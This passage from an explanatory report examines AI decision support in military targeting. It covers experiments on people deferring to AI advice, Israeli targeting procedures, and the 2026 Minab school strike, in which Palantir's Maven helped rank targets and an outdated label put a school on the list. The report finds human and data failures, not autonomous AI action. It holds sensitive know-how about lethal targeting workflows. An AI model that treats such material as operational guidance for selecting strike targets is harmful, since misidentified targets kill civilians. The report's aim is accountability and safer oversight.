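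When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants in a laboratory reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and the 423 online participants did so 67 per cent of the time. In those cases, accuracy in the laboratory fell from 72 to 54 per cent. The participants were civilians, and the task did not resemble real targeting. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether people trusted the robot because it was a machine or would have deferred to any partner.

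### The experiment closest to Gaza

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. The two experiments had 2,015 participants, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when many civilians were at risk. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

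This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. It does not refute the officers Abraham interviewed, who described a wartime unit whose superiors had already approved wide use of the lists. One said that commanders shouted for more targets. The experiment also measured how readily people approved strikes, not how well they caught wrong ones. A soldier who distrusts software could still approve a false target, or could reject good and bad recommendations alike.

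### Training, explanations and time

In the Israeli experiment, more detailed information removed the gap between human and AI sources. The researchers also report that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. But an explanation that makes people approve more strikes is an improvement only if the additional targets are real.

In a civilian experiment reported in *Who Should I Trust* (2023), people who saw the AI's confidence score agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. They did no better overall than people working without AI. Participants did somewhat better when the system also took account of how likely each person was to be right. A commander shown a score of 0.94, like the one in The Cove's coalition strike, might therefore agree with the AI more readily without making better decisions.

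The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and 4.6 per cent of the time when they read that its testing was still in progress. In the experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Training officers to rely on test results will help only if the results are honestly reported and apply to the place where the officers are fighting.

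The evidence on time is weaker. Horowitz and Kahn made rounds harder by changing both the time limit and how much of the aircraft people could see, so their results cannot show how much a few more seconds would help. In Holbrook's experiment, participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, and most still deferred to the AI. An officer needs time to consult evidence, but extra minutes looking at the same score may not improve the decision.

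Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such methods reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants had committed to an answer before the robot gave its advice, so forming a first opinion is not enough to prevent overreliance when that opinion rests on little evidence.

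### When approval amounts to judgment

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake that involved no AI. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all led Ray Ramos, a US Army platoon leader, to think that the enemy was approaching. He authorised fire at the wrong place, and two American soldiers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

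The acceptance of responsibility was clear, but it came too late to prevent the error. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting a machine make the decision. Rules for AI-assisted attacks should likewise help officers find reasons not to attack.

Such a rule would need to specify at least four things:

- *Information.* The officer should see the underlying intelligence, the tool's error rate in similar conditions, and at least one source that does not depend on the tool. Checking the sex of a person on the list would not count.
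- *Time.* Commanders should set a minimum review time and limit the number of targets to what their staff can examine. An hour on each of 100 targets a day would take 13 analysts working eight-hour shifts, which a large intelligence service could afford.
- *Power to refuse.* An officer should be able to reject a target, or leave it undecided, without having to prove that the software is wrong. Quotas for targets would undermine this.
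- *Proof that the check works.* Units should record refusals and occasionally insert false targets, as airport security services do with images of weapons. If a tool is wrong about ten targets in a hundred and officers reject only one, at least nine errors have passed.

No experiment has shown how many mistakes these four measures would prevent in combat. The case for independent information is the strongest, because people deferred most when they had no way to check.

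Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have identified a problem that even perfect checking would not solve. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies used to leave many of these targets alone because they could not find them. If software finds far more, an army can cause much more destruction without breaking any rule. They suggest presuming an AI-assisted strike unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this could encourage the other side to hide among civilians. The problem is still a reason to hold senior commanders responsible for the size of a target list as well as for each name on it.

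### The five questions

1. *Who is answerable?* The operational commander who approves the strike. An analyst and an intelligence officer are responsible for identifying the target. This is more precise than the American directive about who decides on an individual attack.

2. *What must that person do before the use of force?* The analyst must examine the software's suggestion independently, and the commander must assess each strike separately. The published account sets no minimum time for either.

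3. *Whom does the commitment bind?* The intelligence procedure is an internal order that binds every Israeli intelligence officer. Unlike the American directive, it clearly covers decision-support software.

4. *Who checks?* Mainly the military itself. Journalists and human rights groups have found more than any published official inquiry, but they have had to rely on leaks and interviews.

5. *What follows a breach?* Soldiers can face discipline or prosecution in Israel. The International Criminal Court also claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine has joined it, which Israel disputes. In either court, a prosecutor would need to know what the officer saw on the screen before approving the target.

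## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American officers had used an AI system to help choose that day's targets, and the school was on their list as a military facility. The Pentagon says the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. Nine months after the strike, the Pentagon has not publicly named anyone in that chain as responsible for it.

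### A school listed as a naval base

The school building once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The Associated Press, quoted in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026), found that online maps labelled the building as a school and that the school's website had extensive information about pupils and teachers.

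*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times in September, gives the fullest account of how the school became a target. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on their list. American intelligence still classified the school site as a Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database that targeting staff use.

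A preliminary inquiry in March found that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had relied on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to a New York Times report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, targeting officials used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. That account is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018. The military's imagery may have been older than reported or less detailed, or the people who examined it may have seen a base because they expected one.

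The missiles landed where they were aimed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described satellite photographs showing that blasts hit at least five other buildings in the Guard compound. Michigan Public (2026) reported that an imagery specialist told NPR the pattern showed "very precise targeting". A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact. The planners had misidentified the building when they chose it as a target.

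The number of deaths and the time between the two missiles remain uncertain. The local prosecutor's final count in April was 156, including 120 pupils, but Bloomberg puts the number of children at 123 or more, and Iranian state media were still using a total of 168 in November. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions reports of two strikes about 40 minutes apart. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* summarises a Drop Site News investigation in which a teacher who survived described two almost simultaneous sounds. If the strikes were 40 minutes apart, somebody might have had time to see children in the rubble and cancel the second missile.

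### What Maven did in the campaign

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from more than 150 sources into one picture, which staff use to plan and coordinate operations. According to War on the Rocks, Maven ran Anthropic's Claude during the war with Iran and helped to propose and rank targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* compares Maven to a food-delivery app, in that it recommends sites its user would probably want to hit.

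Staff use Maven after the first intelligence is gathered and before the final reviews. They load the record of a site, including its label, and compare possible targets with the aims of the operation. The system helps them produce a list. The school was labelled a Guard facility when its record was loaded, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

Preparing such lists used to take staff hours. With Maven, much of the work took several minutes, people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Intercept (2026) reported that the British monitoring group Airwars found that far more sites were targeted in the first days of the war than in any recent American or Israeli campaign.

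Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said humans kept the final decision on what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Maven is not a weapon, so on an ordinary reading the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover it.

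### Did AI contribute to the error?

Within weeks of the strike, Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, and the origin of the error supports their view. The false label came from an old record that nobody had corrected, and an army using paper files could have had the same record. An outdated database entry also went unnoticed before the Belgrade embassy bombing, which involved no AI.

The Pentagon's investigation found that AI played a secondary part, according to officials who described it to Bloomberg. Some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government is primarily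 responsible for the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

By the officials' account, staff assumed that Maven had done a check that nobody had assigned to it, which is not quite automation bias. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that after the strike Palantir built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Maven probably could not do this, or not nearly as well, on 28 February.

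Old data and people's failure to correct it therefore explain how the school became a target. Misplaced trust in AI probably removed one chance to catch the mistake, though the evidence for this comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished report. There is no public evidence that a model mistook the school for a base in an image. No official has said publicly what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab file, and its use elsewhere in the campaign does not establish what it did with this file. Maven's records might help establish that if they show what was on the screen and who opened the file.

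### The check that nobody made

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts misidentified the target. The Biden administration responded by building up teams to prevent such mistakes. The teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who may be there and look for ways to attack it that are less dangerous to civilians.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Senior officers had advised him to keep the programme, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). Two days after the strike, Hegseth told reporters that the campaign had "no stupid rules of engagement".

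No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine, but no rule required them.

The officials did not know whether a review would have saved the school. A team that consulted only the main database would have found the same false label. But reviewers mapping the civilian surroundings usually look beyond that database, and an ordinary online map showed a school. Of all the missed chances, a review seems the most likely to have worked. Ten people could not have studied 1,000 targets closely, but they could have started with those next to a town.

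Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its work on civilian harm. An assistant can search records faster than a person can, but only those the department has kept.

### Nine months without a published report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but President Trump at first blamed Iran, then told reporters he didn't "know enough about it". By 6 March, investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*.

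Later that month Hegseth announced a formal command investigation and promised to share the truth "when we have it". A general from outside Centcom would lead the inquiry, which gave it some independence, but Cooper, whose command had carried out the attack, had ordered the inquiry.

In May Cooper told members of Congress that he was committed to transparency. He linked the damage to an American attack, but also said the school stood on an "active" cruise missile base. The UN mission found no evidence that anyone had used the school for military purposes. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

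Officials told Bloomberg that the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In late November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

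Earlier American inquiries into mistaken strikes give a standard of comparison:

| Strike | Admission | Published findings | Discipline | Money for victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | Within days | Public CIA testimony after about ten weeks | One CIA officer dismissed, six managers reprimanded | $4.5 million |
| Hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 | Within days | Redacted report after about seven months | 16 people, none of them charged with a crime | Condolence payments |
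| Family in Kabul, 2021 | After 19 days | Summary after about two months | None | Condolence payments offered |
| School in Minab, 2026 | No formal admission after nine months | None | None announced | None announced |

The United States was never strict about punishing such mistakes, as the Kabul case shows. But in the three earlier cases the government admitted the mistake and explained it publicly, so outsiders could judge the explanation. The Pentagon still counts total civilian deaths, and it acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that this figure leaves out deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

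Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the Minab report. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered one such demand in July, and more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 8 October. In September Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. According to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), the resolution accuses him of ignoring laws meant to protect civilians and connects this with the school strike.

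The annual defence bill could force the Pentagon to hand over its final report on the strike. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, added a provision to the House committee's version that would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of its completion. The Senate draft also seeks to compel its release. The House wording is weak because the 30 days begin only when the Pentagon calls the investigation complete, and in October it still called it ongoing. The committee could also receive the report without the public seeing it.

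### Was anyone reckless?

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It considered the failure to update the database and confirm that the building was a military target to be more than negligence. It wrote that the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, and a White House spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

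The finding concerns the United States as a state. Convicting an individual would be harder, because a court would have to establish what that person knew. The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed, but may not have known that anyone would attack it seven years later. The commander knew about the attack but may have seen only the label. It is therefore possible that neither knew enough to be reckless. The case would be much stronger against a commander who knew that the records were often years out of date and approved targets without asking for them to be rechecked. Even then, recklessness would generally not be enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court (ICC).

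The failure to take precautions is easier to establish. Just Security observes that an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility might have expected little harm to civilians, so the attack could appear proportionate. But the reliability of that estimate depends on how well the target was checked. A working school is clearly civilian, and looking at a current map is plainly feasible.

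### Faster targeting and slower checking

Congress heard the general argument about speed at a hearing on 16 September, days before Bloomberg published its account. Military Times reported that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, and that critics argued AI could propose targets faster than people can authenticate them.

Minab supports this warning, but the time for checking was short because leaders had decided how many targets they wanted, when they wanted them and how many people would check them. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, and Maven made it practical to prepare one quickly. The school was a fixed site, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so nobody faced the ninety-second deadline of The Cove's imagined commander. Spending fifteen minutes on each of 1,000 targets would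 take 250 hours, or one working day for about 32 analysts.

War on the Rocks argues that AI could also improve the checking of targets. One model could propose targets while another looked for legal, ethical and strategic reasons to reject them. This would be well suited to catching an error like the one at Minab. Software can compare thousands of database entries with recent images, maps and analysts' notes without getting tired, and a conflict between "Guard facility" and "elementary school" is easy to flag.

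Centcom has taken up part of this idea. The Russian news site 72news, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Centcom has added public data on where civilians are, made dozens of changes to Maven and begun using AI to check what a building is for. Palantir's new function has already caught some anomalies, according to the person who described it to Bloomberg, but nobody has published how many it caught or missed. Some defence officials privately warn that a similar mistake is still quite likely.

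Such a tool can compare only the records it can access, and the analyst's 2019 note was in a separate system. It could also make the original problem worse if staff hear that Maven now checks the intelligence and stop checking it themselves. The answer is to write down which checks the software performs and which a person must still make.

The case also exposes a weakness in the House bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. Commanders could have met that requirement by checking the military's old database, which would have wrongly identified the school as a base. A second source is useful only if its information is recent and has a different origin.

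### The five questions

1. *Who is answerable?* The Pentagon's answer is the operator and the chain of command, and Palantir agrees that the fault does not lie with its software. Yet the public still doesn't know who approved the target. The phrase also fits the case badly, because the old data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is outside Centcom's chain of command. The two lines of authority meet at the secretary of defense, who also cut the civilian-harm teams. If "the chain of command" means anything here, it includes Hegseth.

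2. *What must that person do before the use of force?* The law of war required everything feasible to verify that the building was a military target. American policy added a duty of appropriate care but did not require a recent image, an independent source or a review by the civilian-harm team.

3. *Whom does the commitment bind?* The law binds the United States, whatever software it uses. The Pentagon's AI principles cover Maven and the people who supply its data, but not Palantir, some of whose employees work at Centcom's headquarters to keep the system running.

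4. *Who checks?* So far, a general appointed by the command under investigation, whose report the Pentagon controls. Congress can demand the report, and the UN mission can publish findings without access to American files. Journalists have supplied most of what the public knows about Maven's part, from sources who could not speak openly.

5. *What follows a breach?* Nothing that the Pentagon has announced. Relatives of the dead are seeking compensation from the United States in a Tehran court, which held its first hearing in late November, but they would struggle to collect an award. Iran says it has also begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries and may turn to the ICC, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet citing Iranian state media. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined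 that court. Iran could accept its jurisdiction for this conflict, but that might also expose Iranian officials, whom the same UN mission accuses of crimes against humanity.
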